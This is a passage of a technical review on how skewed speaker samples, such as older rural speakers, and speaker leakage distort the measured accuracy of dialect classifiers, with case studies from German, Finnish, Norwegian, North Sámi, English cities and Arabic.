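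The practice fails when researchers use such recordings to represent people the selection rule left out. Liang argues in *Parameters of representativeness* that linguists should describe a target population by explicit parameters, and that a speaker represents it better the more of these parameters they match. Suppose a health line in Changsha wants to classify its callers' speech. Its target population is people of all ages and both sexes, talking freely on the telephone. An older man from Changsha reading sentences for a survey matches this population in place but little else. He would be a much better match if the task were to catalogue survey tapes from the 1970s.

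Dialectologists choose older speakers because they believe younger people speak differently. If they are right, recordings of older men are a poor guide to how their grandchildren speak.

For translation and speech recognition, the old-fashioned dialect in YuBao is plausibly the harder case. A model that can match an older man's sentence with its Mandarin equivalent should do the same more easily for a young woman whose speech is closer to Mandarin, although Chang and colleagues did not test this. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a dialect classifier, which has to tell dialects apart and has fewer differences to use the closer young people's speech is to the standard.

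The Chinese project's recordings are likely to see more use of this kind. The project's aims include developing and using language resources as well as preserving them, according to the Standardization Administration of China's *Specification for protection of language resources of China* (2025), a national standard that builds on the project's experience and took effect in March 2026.

### Samples that skew young

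Convenience can also skew samples toward younger, more educated speakers. University researchers can most easily reach students and colleagues, and a University of Bamberg guide to linguistic fieldwork suggests that fieldworkers consider interviewing people their own age because they may connect with them more easily. When the fieldworkers are students, this advice leads to young samples. The mix of ages depends on where researchers advertise. For the Swiss German corpus *STT4SG-350* (2023), they recruited speakers through universities, high schools, and a job platform for seniors.

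Unlike a requirement to speak dialect, a requirement to speak English can favour younger people in China. In *CS-Dialogue* (2025), a corpus of Chinese speakers who switch between Mandarin and English, nobody was older than 53 and most speakers were between 18 and 27. The researchers suggest that younger people are more often bilingual, or that older people with good enough English were hard to recruit.

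Whether social media recordings skew towards the young, as Zaghouani warns, depends on what researchers look for. For *WildElder* (2025), researchers searched online videos for older people speaking Mandarin and collected 33.7 hours from 619 videos. Most of the clips come from people aged 70 to 85. The researchers say the mix of ages reflects what was available online, so it doesn't show how common each age group is.

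One corpus of the Saarbrücken dialect of German has mostly young speakers. For *Saar-Voice*, Oberkircher, Alabi and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people whom the research team already knew, which they call convenience sampling. Six were under 36 and none was over 65. Each read sentences aloud in a soundproof booth, mostly from dialect books, and more than a third of the material was poetry. Two people supply 39% of the almost six hours of recordings. Oberkircher and colleagues made the corpus mainly for speech synthesis, in which a computer reads text aloud, so they had less need for a cross-section of the population than the makers of a classifier would.

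All nine said they spoke dialect at least several times a week, and seven had spoken mainly dialect as children. But only one reported speaking almost pure dialect now. Most described their speech as a mixture of dialect and Standard German, and some said they mainly spoke Standard German, so a fieldworker looking for NORMs would have rejected nearly all of them.

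## How can a skewed choice of speakers mislead a classifier?

A skewed corpus can mislead in three ways. The classifier's score may be based mostly on speakers who are rare in the target population. The classifier may learn to recognise a speaker trait, such as age, that goes with one dialect in the corpus but not elsewhere. Or it may learn real dialect features that most people in the target population no longer use. One corpus can have all three problems, but they arise under different conditions and affect the results differently.

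### Groups that are rare or missing in the corpus

A classifier's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on each group of speakers, weighted by the group's share of the test:

overall accuracy = sum over all groups of (group's share × accuracy on that group)

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of older speakers and 65% of everyone else. If 95% of the speakers in the corpus are older, its accuracy on the corpus is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.65, or 88.75%. If 20% of the target population is older, its accuracy on that population is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.65, or 70%.

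With two groups, the gap between these figures is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in accuracy, here 0.75 × 25, or 18.75 points. If either difference is zero, the gap disappears, so a corpus made up mostly of pensioners still gives the right overall accuracy for a classifier that is equally accurate for both groups.

When a skewed choice of speakers misleads a classifier, its accuracy differs between groups. Researchers can see this difference only if they score each group separately and have recorded enough people in each. In a test with one clip from each of 95 older and five younger speakers, the standard error of the accuracy for the younger group would be about 21 percentage points. If the corpus contains nobody from a group, the accuracy for that group is unknown, and the overall score does not show that the group is missing.

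The groups also have to be narrow enough. The 90% in the example might come from lifelong villagers who left school at 12. A retired teacher who has lived in three cities is also an older speaker, but the classifier may do much worse on her.

Gutscher and Pucher (2025), in *Audio-Based Classification and Geographic Regression of Austrian Dialects*, used recordings of 304 speakers from 108 places. Their selection criteria included little schooling, manual work and long residence in one area, much as in older dialect surveys, but the speakers were split almost evenly between people over 65 and people aged 18 to 35. The best classifier labelled 73% of clips correctly across six dialect groups. They don't report accuracy separately for the two age groups, although they have the recordings to do so, and their corpus can't be used to measure it for graduates or people in their forties. They warn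 that the results may not generalise to other social or professional groups.

Fischbach, Kleen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Preprocessing Matter?*, used a German corpus of men aged 18 to 23, 45 to 55, and 65 and over. They trained and tested their classifier only on the oldest men, partly for their "presumed higher dialect competence" and partly to save computing time. The classifier chose between 20 dialects and had an average F1 of 0.23 over 250 random divisions of the speakers. That score does not measure how well it would classify the younger men in the corpus, or women, who are not in the corpus.

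The difference in a classifier's accuracy between groups of speakers can be fairly small. Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?*, classified 500 German speakers into nine regions using embeddings from the speech recogniser Whisper. Averaged over the regions, their classifier was right 49% of the time, against 11% by chance. It scored 49% among men and 43% among women. If a corpus contained only men and half the target population were women, a gap of this size would make the reported score 3 percentage points too high.

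The gap may be larger for a group with very little training data. Perez-Toro and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 65% of Bavarian speakers, with 100 in the corpus, but only 10% of South Franconian speakers, with 13. Across all nine regions, the share of speakers it identified rose closely with the region's sample size. Part of this effect may have come from the labels, because a classifier can do better in training by choosing a large class when the evidence is unclear. That part wouldn't apply to an underrepresented age group, since the classifier isn't predicting age.

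There is also evidence that age matters little among most adults. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026), a study of voice commands in American English, merged the adult age groups, partly because earlier studies of the same recordings had found little difference between them. But it excluded speakers aged 55 and over, who dominate many dialect corpora, as potentially too varied to treat as one group. The finding also concerns speech recognition, so it is weak evidence about dialect classifiers.

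The arithmetic of leaving groups out is certain, but the 25-point gap in the example is made up. None of these studies shows how much less accurate a dialect classifier is on young or well-educated speakers.

### Traits of the speakers that stand in for dialect

Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of speakers of dialects A and B, and 80% of the A speakers are old but only 20% of the B speakers are. A classifier that detects only age, and labels old voices A and young voices B, would be right for 80% of the speakers. In a target population where the two dialects are equally common and age is unrelated to dialect, it would be right for only 50%, the same as chance. Age is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the corpus but not in the target population.

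A classifier can use age as a shortcut only if the mix of ages differs between the dialects, however old the speakers are overall. Suppose 95% of the speakers of both dialects are old. A program that labels every old speaker A and every young speaker B gets 95% of A's speakers right and 5% of B's, an average of 50%, so the classifier gains nothing in training from detecting age. A corpus made up entirely of older people can therefore be free of age shortcuts even though it leaves out younger speakers completely.

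Small corpora can have such differences by accident. Suppose researchers randomly pick four speakers for each of two dialects, as many as the Turkish corpus has per dialect, from a population that is half women. In about 29% of such draws, the numbers of women in the two dialects will differ by at least two, for example one in the first and three in the second. A program that detects only sex would then label at least 75% of the speakers correctly. With 50 speakers per dialect, an equally large difference in proportions would occur roughly once in a million draws. Without knowing the sex and age of the 16 Turkish speakers, nobody can check whether Işık and Artuner's classifiers had such a cue.

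When a classifier relies on a shortcut, its errors depend on the trait it uses. In the age example, the program labels every old speaker as A, including those who speak B. A classifier that also uses some real dialect features would make fewer of these errors, but it would still tend to label old speakers of B as A and young speakers of A as B. Its accuracy would also drop if researchers tested it on speakers who were all about the same age.

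#### How age changes a voice

Older people often speak more slowly, pause more and articulate less clearly because they have less control over their vocal organs, as *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) explains. Women's voices also tend to get lower with age, while men's tend to rise late in life. Fischbach and colleagues cite measurements of 2,472 German-speaking men, whose average pitch was 113 hertz for those in their sixties and 121 hertz for those in their seventies. Pitch alone would be a poor guide to a man's age, though, because the standard deviation within each group was 18 to 20 hertz, much larger than the difference between the averages.

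Voice quality also changes with age, because older vocal folds often vibrate less regularly, which makes a voice sound hoarse or breathy. The harmonics-to-noise ratio measures this by comparing the energy of the regular vibration with that of the noise. A ratio of 20 decibels means that about 99% of the energy is regular, since 10 × log₁₀(99/1) is about 20. At 0 decibels, regular vibration and noise have equal energy.

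Some of these cues may also carry information about dialect. Fischbach and colleagues found that their classifier relied on a speaker's pitch range, and that articulation rate also mattered because it determines how much speech fits into a 10-second clip. A clip holds 50 syllables at five syllables a second but only 40 at four. If the speakers of one dialect in a corpus are older and talk more slowly, the classifier can't separate the effect of dialect on speaking rate from the effect of age. However, making all the clips equally loud did not significantly change the score.

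#### What an embedding contains

A classifier can use a trait as a shortcut only if its description of the clip contains information about that trait. When the description is an embedding, researchers check for that information by training a small program, called a probe, to predict the trait from the embedding's numbers.

Speech data almost always carry information about the speaker's sex. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) used 2,307 hours of speech by 393 members of Israel's parliament. Its probe predicted sex with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 86% for always answering "male". For people it had not been trained on, its age predictions were off by 6.3 years on average. Perez-Toro and colleagues got similar results from their German speakers, with 99% accuracy for sex and an average error of 4.4 years for age. The 4.4-year error is less impressive than it looks, because two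 thirds of these speakers were between 21 and 30 and guessing the same age for everyone would have been off by only about 7 years.

A probe trained to detect age may partly detect a speaker's generation. Marmor and colleagues applied their age probe to early and late recordings of the same Israeli politicians, some recorded up to 15 years apart. It estimated that each person had aged only a year or two, however much time had passed. The probe had learned how older people differ from younger people, not how one person changes with age. For a dialect classifier, such generational differences would make age harder to separate from dialect, because generations also differ in how much dialect they use.

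In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained embeddings on English recordings by about 9,000 volunteers. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers, could easily recover a speaker's sex. Age and accent were encoded more weakly, and recovering them mostly took a more complex probe. The simplest kind of dialect classifier works like a linear probe, so it could probably exploit an imbalance in speakers' sex more easily than one in their age. Only about 5% of the speakers in this data set were seniors, so the result is less informative about old voices.

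Schooling is the trait with the least evidence. In *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) tested embeddings of short voice commands in English. Their probes predicted sex, age, dialect and whether a person was a native speaker better than chance, but could not consistently detect socio-economic background (low, medium or affluent). A command of a few seconds leaves little room for signs of schooling. Schooling may be much easier to detect in a long interview in a country where people learn the standard language mainly at school.

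Herron and colleagues also found that when they further trained the models to transcribe speech, sex and age became harder to detect in the later processing layers, while dialect remained about as detectable as before. A dialect classifier that uses those layers may therefore be less able to rely on age.

#### Whether dialect classifiers use these traits

Perez-Toro and colleagues tested whether a dialect classifier was using speakers' age and sex as a shortcut. They first trained a classifier on only age and sex, and it scored 14%, close to the 11% expected by chance. The nine regions in their corpus hardly differed in age and sex, so there was no shortcut to learn, and removing age and sex information from the embeddings changed the score of the classifier that used them by less than 2 points. The result shows that a classifier doesn't necessarily use a trait just because the embedding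 contains it, but not what would happen in a corpus where one dialect's speakers were much older than another's.

Results from Romanian are harder to interpret. In *MoRoVoc*, Avram, Bănescu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell standard Romanian from the Romanian spoken in Moldova, using 93 hours of parliamentary speech. They also trained some versions to discard information about sex or age.

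| Information the model learned to discard | Accuracy, smaller model | Accuracy, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.4% |
| Sex | 78.2% | 76.6% |
| Age | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Sex and age | 70.5% | 77.5% |

None of the test speakers were in the training data, so a model that relied on sex or age should do better without that information. Five of the six altered versions did better. But if both traits were shortcuts, discarding both should have helped the smaller model most, and its accuracy fell instead. This kind of training can also improve accuracy for other reasons, such as making it harder for a model to memorise its training data. The table is therefore only weak evidence that the original models used sex or age as shortcuts.

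There is better evidence for another shortcut, in which the classifier relies on the voices of individual speakers. Kuparinen, in *Effects of Speaker Bias in Dialect Identification and Automatic Transcription*, considers this problem especially serious in dialectology. It can arise even if the speakers of every dialect have the same mix of ages and schooling.

### Dialect features that younger speakers no longer use

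Dialect levelling mainly removes the most noticeable local forms, and their replacements need not be the national standard ones. In Newcastle, the traditional vowels in "face" and "goat" glide towards the centre of the mouth. *General Northern English* explains that middle-class speakers there have been moving to steady vowels used across much of the north of England, so they sound less local but still northern.

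Levelling can mislead a classifier even if it has learned only real dialect features. Suppose that 90% of older speakers of dialect A use an old verb ending, but only 10% of older speakers of dialect B do. A classifier that answers "A" when it detects the ending and "B" otherwise correctly classifies 90% of the older speakers of each dialect. If 30% of young A speakers and 5% of young B speakers use the ending, the same classifier correctly classifies 30% of the young A speakers and 95% of the young B speakers, an average of 62.5%.

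The ending is still good evidence of A when it occurs, but most young people don't use it, so the classifier's errors are mainly young speakers of A labeled as B. With many dialects and many features, a classifier would tend to put young people's clips in whichever class is closest to the standard. An age shortcut, by contrast, would produce errors in both directions.

Adding young speakers to the training data would help if the two dialects also differed among young speakers in ways the classifier had not learned to use from the older speakers' recordings. It would not help if the ending were the only difference between the dialects, because the classifier would have no other feature to use.

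#### How far generations differ

In *Between (anti-)grammar and identity*, a study of the Brabantish dialects of Dutch, 21 of the 23 older respondents had the dialect as their first language, but only one of the younger respondents did. A classifier trained on the older group would learn mainly from native speakers, but it would mostly be used on people who learned the dialect as a second language or not at all.

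In other places the difference is smaller. Linguists often compare older and younger people recorded at the same time and treat the difference as a sign of change over the decades, a method based on the apparent-time hypothesis. Jeszenszky, Stöckle and colleagues (2019) used it on Swiss German in *Spatio-Temporal Prediction of Dialectal Variant Usage*. The survey *Exploring Diachronic and Diatopic Changes in Dialect Continua* (2024) reports that a speaker's age did not significantly predict more than half of the variants they considered. They explain their results by noting that dialect vocabulary tends to change more with age than syntax does. *Effects of mobility on dialect change*, a study of Swiss German, cites earlier research showing that the rate of change also varies with sex, social class and education.

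A classifier trained on older people is likely to lose more accuracy on young speakers of Brabantish than on young speakers of Swiss German. It will probably also lose more accuracy if it relies on vocabulary than if it relies on word order.

#### Five cities in the north of England

*General Northern English*, published in 2020, used a classifier to measure how far the accents of five English cities had levelled. The recordings came from the English Dialects App, a phone app that asks users how they say various things and guesses where they are from. Users can also record themselves reading the story of the boy who cried wolf, and about 3,500 people in Britain and Ireland had done so by the time of the study.

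The researchers chose 105 of these people, from Leeds, Liverpool, Manchester, Newcastle and Sheffield. The group's average age was 31, two thirds had a degree or equivalent qualification, and 59% were women. The researchers contrast this group with the old rural men studied in traditional dialectology. They consider it well suited to their question because educated speakers are likely to have fewer local features.

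For each speaker, the first two formants of 23 vowels were measured, using one word per vowel. Gliding vowels were measured at two points, giving 60 numbers per speaker. Each speaker's numbers were then rescaled to reduce differences due to the size of the mouth and throat.

The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the measurements. The researchers trained separate forests for each city to classify speakers as coming from that city or from one of the other four. To test a speaker, they trained a forest without that person, using equal numbers of people from inside and outside the city, and repeated this 100 times with different samples. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

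| City | Speakers | Accuracy | Share of the city's own speakers recognised | Outsiders most often mistaken for locals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool | 17 | 82% | 86% | Manchester, 24% |
| Newcastle | 19 | 71% | 73% | Sheffield, 37% |
| Leeds | 27 | 67% | 74% | Sheffield, 53% |
| Manchester | 23 | 63% | 72% | Leeds, 45% |
| Sheffield | 19 | 55% | 60% | Leeds, 60% |

The random forests could barely separate Leeds from Sheffield, and the Sheffield forests were as likely to accept a speaker from Leeds as one from Sheffield. Liverpool's accent was more distinct, and the researchers suggest that local pride may have protected it from levelling.

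These results fit the idea that levelled speech is harder to classify, but they don't rule out other explanations. Leeds and Sheffield are only about 50 kilometres apart, and linguists had described their accents as similar long before the study. The researchers had no comparable group of older, less educated speakers from the same cities, so nobody knows how well the forests would have separated them. The samples are also small. When the researchers gave the Sheffield forests only the two most useful measurements instead of all 60, accuracy rose from 55% to 66%, which suggests that the full version had learned chance patterns in the training speakers.

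The study is more informative about which cues a classifier learns. Only one of the ten measurements that helped the forests most, two for each city, matched a feature that linguists had already described as typical of that city. The forests recognised Manchester speakers mainly by the start of the vowel in "near", which these speakers pronounce with the tongue lower and further back. The forests correctly identified two Manchester speakers with this pronunciation in all 100 rounds, although one had an otherwise very standard accent and the other had clear northern features.

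According to the researchers, a classifier favours features that nearly everyone in a city shares and few people elsewhere have, even if the difference is slight. Listeners pay more attention to striking features. The researchers warn that if most of the training speakers have fairly standard accents, the model may fail on someone with a very strong local accent, because that person differs from the others in the sample.

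The Newcastle speakers in this sample were distinctive largely because they sounded closer to southern standard English than the others did, and their typical vowels included none of the traditional Newcastle glides. A random forest trained on them would probably misclassify an elderly shipyard worker from the same city. The same reasoning suggests that a classifier trained on elderly villagers would learn the old features they share and miss the subtler ones, like the Manchester "near", that survive in educated young people's speech. This is an inference, since the study had only one kind of sample.

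#### What listeners do with the same voices

In *Feature attention and accent recognition*, Montgomery, Vriesendorp and Walker (2025) played recordings from the same study to 98 people from the south-east of England and from Yorkshire and the Humber. For each city, they chose one woman aged 20 to 31 whose voice the forests had identified especially well. Listeners clicked whenever they noticed something about the accent, explained their clicks, and then chose which of the five cities the speaker came from.

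Listeners placed the Liverpool speaker correctly 93.5% of the time and the Newcastle speaker 80.4%. They were poor at placing the other three, and listeners from Yorkshire did no better overall than those from the south-east. The same cities were easy to identify in both studies. This gives some support to the view that the accents of Leeds, Manchester and Sheffield really have become hard to tell apart, although one speaker can't represent a whole city.

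Listeners and the random forests relied on different cues. The listeners commented most often on the vowel in words such as "duck", followed by the consonants k and t. Almost a third of the comments on the Liverpool voice were about its k, which Liverpool speakers often pronounce with friction. The forests could not use this cue because the researchers had measured only vowels. The forests identified the Leeds speaker correctly 97% of the time, while most listeners could not place her. Levelled speech can contain regional information that people don't notice. However, Montgomery and colleagues had picked this voice because the forests did well on it.

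#### Testing older and younger speakers from the same places

Dialectologists have good evidence that generations speak differently, and the five-city study shows that a classifier can perform poorly on young, educated speakers. Neither shows how much accuracy a classifier trained on older speakers loses on younger ones. To measure that, researchers would have to compare its accuracy on younger speakers with its accuracy on other older speakers from the same places. The German corpus that Fischbach and colleagues used and the Austrian corpus that Gutscher and Pucher used both contain old and young speakers. The Austrian corpus would allow only a partial test, since its young speakers also had little schooling and had stayed in one area, which probably makes their speech less levelled than that of other people their age.

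## Does the accuracy hold for new speakers and new recordings?

Accuracy usually falls, often by tens of percentage points, when researchers test a dialect classifier on people who were absent from its training data. It can fall further, sometimes to chance, when the recordings come from a different source or situation. For corpora of older speakers, the most relevant test would be to train a classifier on old people and test it on their younger neighbours, but nobody seems to have published one.

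### Finnish and Norwegian interviews

Kuparinen (2026) measured speaker leakage in the most detail, dividing each of two collections of dialect interviews in two ways. The Finnish collection has 99 interviews from 50 places, mostly from the 1960s, with about 65 hours of speech in eight dialects. The Norwegian collection has about 173 hours of speech from 465 speakers in 159 places. Its dialects are very unevenly represented, with 137 speakers of the South-Western dialects and only three from Helgeland, so Kuparinen merged some of the smallest groups, leaving nine dialects.

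For the speaker-dependent split, Kuparinen put 80% of each person's clips into training, 10% into a development set for choosing settings, and 10% into the test set. For the speaker-independent split, Kuparinen divided whole interviews in the same proportions and made sure every dialect appeared in all three sets.

Kuparinen used the same kind of linear classifier for Finnish and Norwegian. Its input came from embeddings, which had 768 numbers for every 25 milliseconds of a Finnish clip and 1,024 for a Norwegian one. Kuparinen summarised each clip by the average of these numbers, their spread, or both, whichever worked best on the development set. For comparison, Kuparinen trained a similar classifier on sequences of two to four letters from the linguists' written transcripts.

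| Training and test data | Finnish | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, same speakers in both | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| Sound, new speakers in the test | 33.4% | 64.5% |
| Sound, one artificial voice per dialect in training | 17% | 17% |
| Transcripts, same speakers in both | 77.8% | 58.9% |
| Transcripts, new speakers in the test | 65.2% | 54.3% |
| Chance | 12.5% | 11.1% |

Accuracy fell by 56 points for Finnish and 28 for Norwegian on new speakers, even though they were the same kind of people as the speakers used in training. They came from the same archives, and linguists had recorded them for the same purpose.

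Hämäläinen and colleagues reported 85% accuracy on the same Finnish interviews, but Kuparinen points out that they used a speaker-dependent split, in which the same speakers appear in the training and test data. The 85% is therefore not an estimate of accuracy on new speakers. That accuracy might still be well above 33%, because their classifier used the transcript as well as the sound.

Kuparinen suggests that Norwegian did better with new speakers because its dialects differ more clearly. The larger number of speakers may also have helped. The Norwegian training set had about 370 people, or roughly 40 per dialect, and the Finnish one about 80, or ten per dialect. With more speakers per dialect, a classifier gains less from memorising individual voices. Uneven classes also explain part of the Norwegian accuracy, since nearly 30% of the speakers belong to one dialect group. Macro F1, which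 weights all dialects equally, was only 0.50 for Norwegian and 0.24 for Finnish.

#### One voice per dialect

Accuracy can fall on new speakers even if the classifier wasn't recognising voices, because new speakers also come from other villages, talk about other things and may use other dialect features. Kuparinen therefore ran a control in which the voice perfectly predicted the dialect.

The control used voice conversion, which changes the speaker's voice in a recording but keeps the words and dialect. Kuparinen converted the training clips so that each dialect had a single voice of its own, and left the test clips in their original voices. A classifier that had learned dialect features should still have detected them in the test clips, while one that had learned the eight or nine artificial voices would have found none of those voices there.

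Accuracy was about 17% in both languages, a few points above chance. The classifiers had evidently learned to recognize individual voices, even though the training clips came from hundreds of people speaking real dialect.

For Finnish, Kuparinen's results make it unlikely that the sound classifier did poorly only because the conversion damaged the dialect features. Kuparinen also trained a speech recogniser on the one-voice clips, transcribed the test clips with it, and gave the transcripts to the text classifier. The macro F1 was 0.46, against 0.16 for the classifier that worked directly on sound. The converted clips therefore still contained a good deal of dialect that the sound classifier had made little use of.

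In the control, voice and dialect coincide completely, which is more extreme than in any real corpus with several speakers per dialect. But the Turkish corpus, with four speakers per dialect, is closer to that extreme than the Norwegian interviews are.

#### What transcripts add

On new Finnish speakers, the classifier that used transcripts was right almost twice as often as the one that used sound. Linguists wrote the transcripts to show how people pronounced their words, for example *lähttöö* where standard Finnish has *lähtee* ("leaves"). The transcripts therefore keep many dialect features but leave out the speaker's voice.

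Manual transcripts are expensive, so Kuparinen also tried automatic ones. The macro F1 on new speakers was 0.24 from sound, 0.48 from automatic transcripts and 0.62 from manual ones. The speech recogniser that produced the automatic transcripts was trained on the same 80 or so people as the sound classifier, so the training interviews contained enough information to do much better than 0.24.

Even with transcripts, accuracy fell from 78% to 65% on new speakers. People return to the same topics and favourite words during an interview, and a text classifier can learn those too. For Norwegian, accuracy on new speakers was slightly lower with transcripts than with sound. Kuparinen noticed that the Norwegian transcripts varied in quality, probably because several institutions had contributed to the collection.

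The recognisers themselves depended much less on familiar voices. Kuparinen found that with new speakers, the share of characters they got wrong rose from 9.7% to 15.9% for Finnish and only from 19.3% to 20.2% for Norwegian. A familiar voice gives a recogniser little help in writing out what is in a clip, but it can be enough for a dialect classifier, because the dialect label is the same for everything a person says.

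### An earlier comparison in North Sámi

Kakouros and Hiovain-Asikainen had found a similar gap three years earlier. They combined four collections of North Sámi, with 147 speakers and 26,140 clips in four dialects. They used a random 20% of all clips for the speaker-dependent test and held out three speakers per dialect, 12 in all, for the speaker-independent test. They averaged the results of each test over three different splits.

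The best system used embeddings from XLS-R, a speech model trained on many languages. It scored 95.0% in the speaker-dependent test and 62.9% with new speakers, where chance was 25%. With mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, an older type of feature, the best speaker-dependent score was 86.1%, and the same version scored only 38.3% with new speakers. The difference between the two types of features was therefore about nine points in the speaker-dependent test but about 25 points with new speakers.

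Kakouros and Hiovain-Asikainen attribute most of the gap to the classifier learning individual speakers' peculiarities, and add that it may also have learned differences in recording conditions. Their 62.9% could slightly underestimate the method's accuracy, because they chose the version of each classifier that scored best on a random tenth of the training clips. The speakers in those clips also appeared in the rest of the training data, which favours versions that are good at recognising voices from the training data.

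The score may also partly reflect differences between countries rather than between traditional dialects. Nearly all the Western Finnmark clips came from Norway, while the Eastern Finnmark clips were split about evenly between Norway and Finland, and the state language influences bilingual speakers' Sámi. The classifier labelled some Torne and Eastern Finnmark clips as Sea Sámi, which Kakouros and Hiovain-Asikainen think could be due to the influence of Norwegian on all three groups.

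### Why few speakers make a score uncertain

Testing a classifier on new speakers gives a fair estimate of its accuracy, but an imprecise one if the test includes only a few speakers. If the classifier gets one clip from a person right, it will probably get that person's next clip right too, because the voice, the accent and often the microphone are the same. The second clip therefore adds less information than a clip from someone else.

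Statisticians measure this with the within-speaker correlation, usually written ρ. It is 0 if a person's clips are no more alike than clips from different people, and 1 if a classifier always gets either all of a person's clips right or all of them wrong. With m clips from each speaker, the number of independent clips that would carry the same information is:

effective number of clips = total clips / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

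Suppose a test has 3,240 clips of three seconds, which is 2.7 hours of speech, as much as in the whole Turkish corpus. They come from 20 speakers, 162 clips each, and ρ is 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 161 × 0.3, or 49.3, so the clips carry the information of about 66 independent ones. If the classifier is right on 85% of them, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 66) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

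Someone who treated all 3,240 clips as independent would report a margin of about 1 point.

The values are assumed, and neither Kuparinen nor Kakouros and Hiovain-Asikainen report a within-speaker correlation. If ρ were 0.3, accuracy on individual speakers would have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points around the 85% average. This is plausible for a classifier that is almost always right on some speakers and right only slightly more than half the time on others.

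Recording more clips from the same speakers barely reduces the margin of error. With only ten clips from each of the 20 speakers, the margin would be 9.5 points, so the other 3,040 clips narrow it by less than one point. Even unlimited clips from 20 speakers would give no more precision than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent clips. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 165 speakers.

The same arithmetic applies to Kuparinen's Finnish test. Kuparinen gives a 95% interval of 31.8% to 34.9% for the accuracy on new speakers. That is about as narrow as one would expect from roughly 3,600 independent clips, so it seems to reflect the choice of clips rather than the choice of people. But the test set was a tenth of the 99 interviews, or about ten people, so most of the eight dialects had a single test speaker. With a ρ of 0.3, the margin of error would be about 16 points.

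Kuparinen's own results show a sign of this variation. The same Finnish classifier had a macro F1 of 0.32 on the development speakers and 0.24 on the test speakers. Part of the difference is because Kuparinen chose the settings that did best on the development set, but part is probably because of which ten people were in each set. Kuparinen acknowledges that the scores depend heavily on the interviews chosen and that limited computing resources allowed only one split. Ten splits that together tested all 99 speakers would have cut the margin to about 5 points.

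For North Sámi, 12 speakers would give a margin of error of about 15 points, or about 9 if the three test sets shared no speakers. Accuracy fell by much more than these margins, by 56 points for Finnish and 32 for North Sámi, so the evidence for speaker leakage is strong. The margins are still wide, so the accuracy on new speakers is known only roughly, and small differences between methods, such as three or four points on the Finnish test, mean very little.

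### New microphones, new situations

A speaker-independent test usually changes the speakers but keeps other conditions the same, such as the equipment, task and interviewer. When the classifier is used in practice, those conditions will change too.

Perez-Toro and colleagues measured the effect of changing the speaking task between training and testing. Their 500 German speakers read digits, commands and sentences aloud, and all but two also talked freely, imagining that they were speaking to someone from their home region. The researchers tested every classifier on new speakers. Their best classifier got its 49% when trained and tested on reading. On free speech, the same classifier got 11%, which is chance level. A classifier trained on free speech got 43% on free speech and 18% on reading.

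The classifier could therefore find regional cues in both kinds of speech, but what it learned from one was almost useless for the other. When the researchers had it estimate a speaker's home town instead of a region, half of its guesses for read speech were within 148 kilometres. For the other kind of speech, the typical error was 363 kilometres, worse than the 242 kilometres it would have been if the classifier had guessed the average location for every speaker.

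Giving the classifier the same amount of speech in both tests did not close the gap. Repeated sentences explained some of it, since the score on reading fell from 48% to 40% when the classifier was tested on sentences that were not in its training data. The microphone also affected accuracy. Across the corpus's four microphones, classifiers averaged 36% when tested on the microphone they were trained on and 27% on the others.

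Embeddings from models built to recognise individual people scored almost as well when the task changed, but they scored only about 24% on the nine regions to begin with. Perez-Toro and colleagues suggest that such embeddings are steadier because they describe a person in much the same way whatever that person is doing. They call this exploratory because they compared only ten kinds of embedding, and the pattern weakened when they left out the two built to recognise speakers.

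Most dialect archives consist of interviews in which older speakers talk at length about village life. If other languages behave like German, a classifier trained on these interviews might fail when the same speakers read out a postcode to a telephone service.

#### Arabic dialects across collections

Researchers have tested Arabic dialect classifiers on new collections more thoroughly than classifiers for most other languages. Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2023), in *On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification*, trained classifiers on about 3,000 hours of YouTube speech from 17 countries, labelled by country. The best reached a macro F1 of 0.92 on other clips from the same collection.

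They then tested the classifier on television news. Because this collection has only broad regional labels, they grouped the 17 countries into four regions, which makes the task easier. The F1 was still a respectable 0.80. On a third collection, clips from YouTube drama series in seven dialects, the F1 was 0.01. Guessing at random among the 17 countries would have scored about 0.08 if the seven dialects were equally common, so the classifier must have given most clips the same few wrong labels.

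The drama test contains only three series per dialect, each with its own cast, music and sound mixing, and actors may exaggerate or soften a dialect. With 21 series in total, the test can show that a classifier is fragile, but it can't give a precise estimate of the classifier's accuracy on dramas in general.

Sullivan and colleagues also tried self-training, in which a classifier labels new recordings and researchers then train on those labels. Using thousands of hours of YouTube videos, found by searching for the names of Arab cities, they raised the F1 on dramas to 0.45. Some versions instead used the video's country as the label, which proved unreliable. A native speaker reviewed a sample of clips from four countries on which the classifier and the country label disagreed, and judged that about three quarters did not belong to the labelled country.

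The YouTube collection contained no Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news broadcasts, so Sullivan and colleagues added some, mostly from television. The F1 on dialect clips from television news then dropped from 0.80 to 0.37. They think the classifier had probably learned to treat the sound of a television broadcast as evidence of standard Arabic.

Newer systems still have trouble with new recordings. In the competition described in *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026), research teams had to identify Arabic dialects in newly collected speech from six countries. The teams knew only that the six were on a list of 20 countries. The organisers' baseline system was right 81% of the time on speech like its training data and 29% of the time on the new recordings, where the best team reached 56%.

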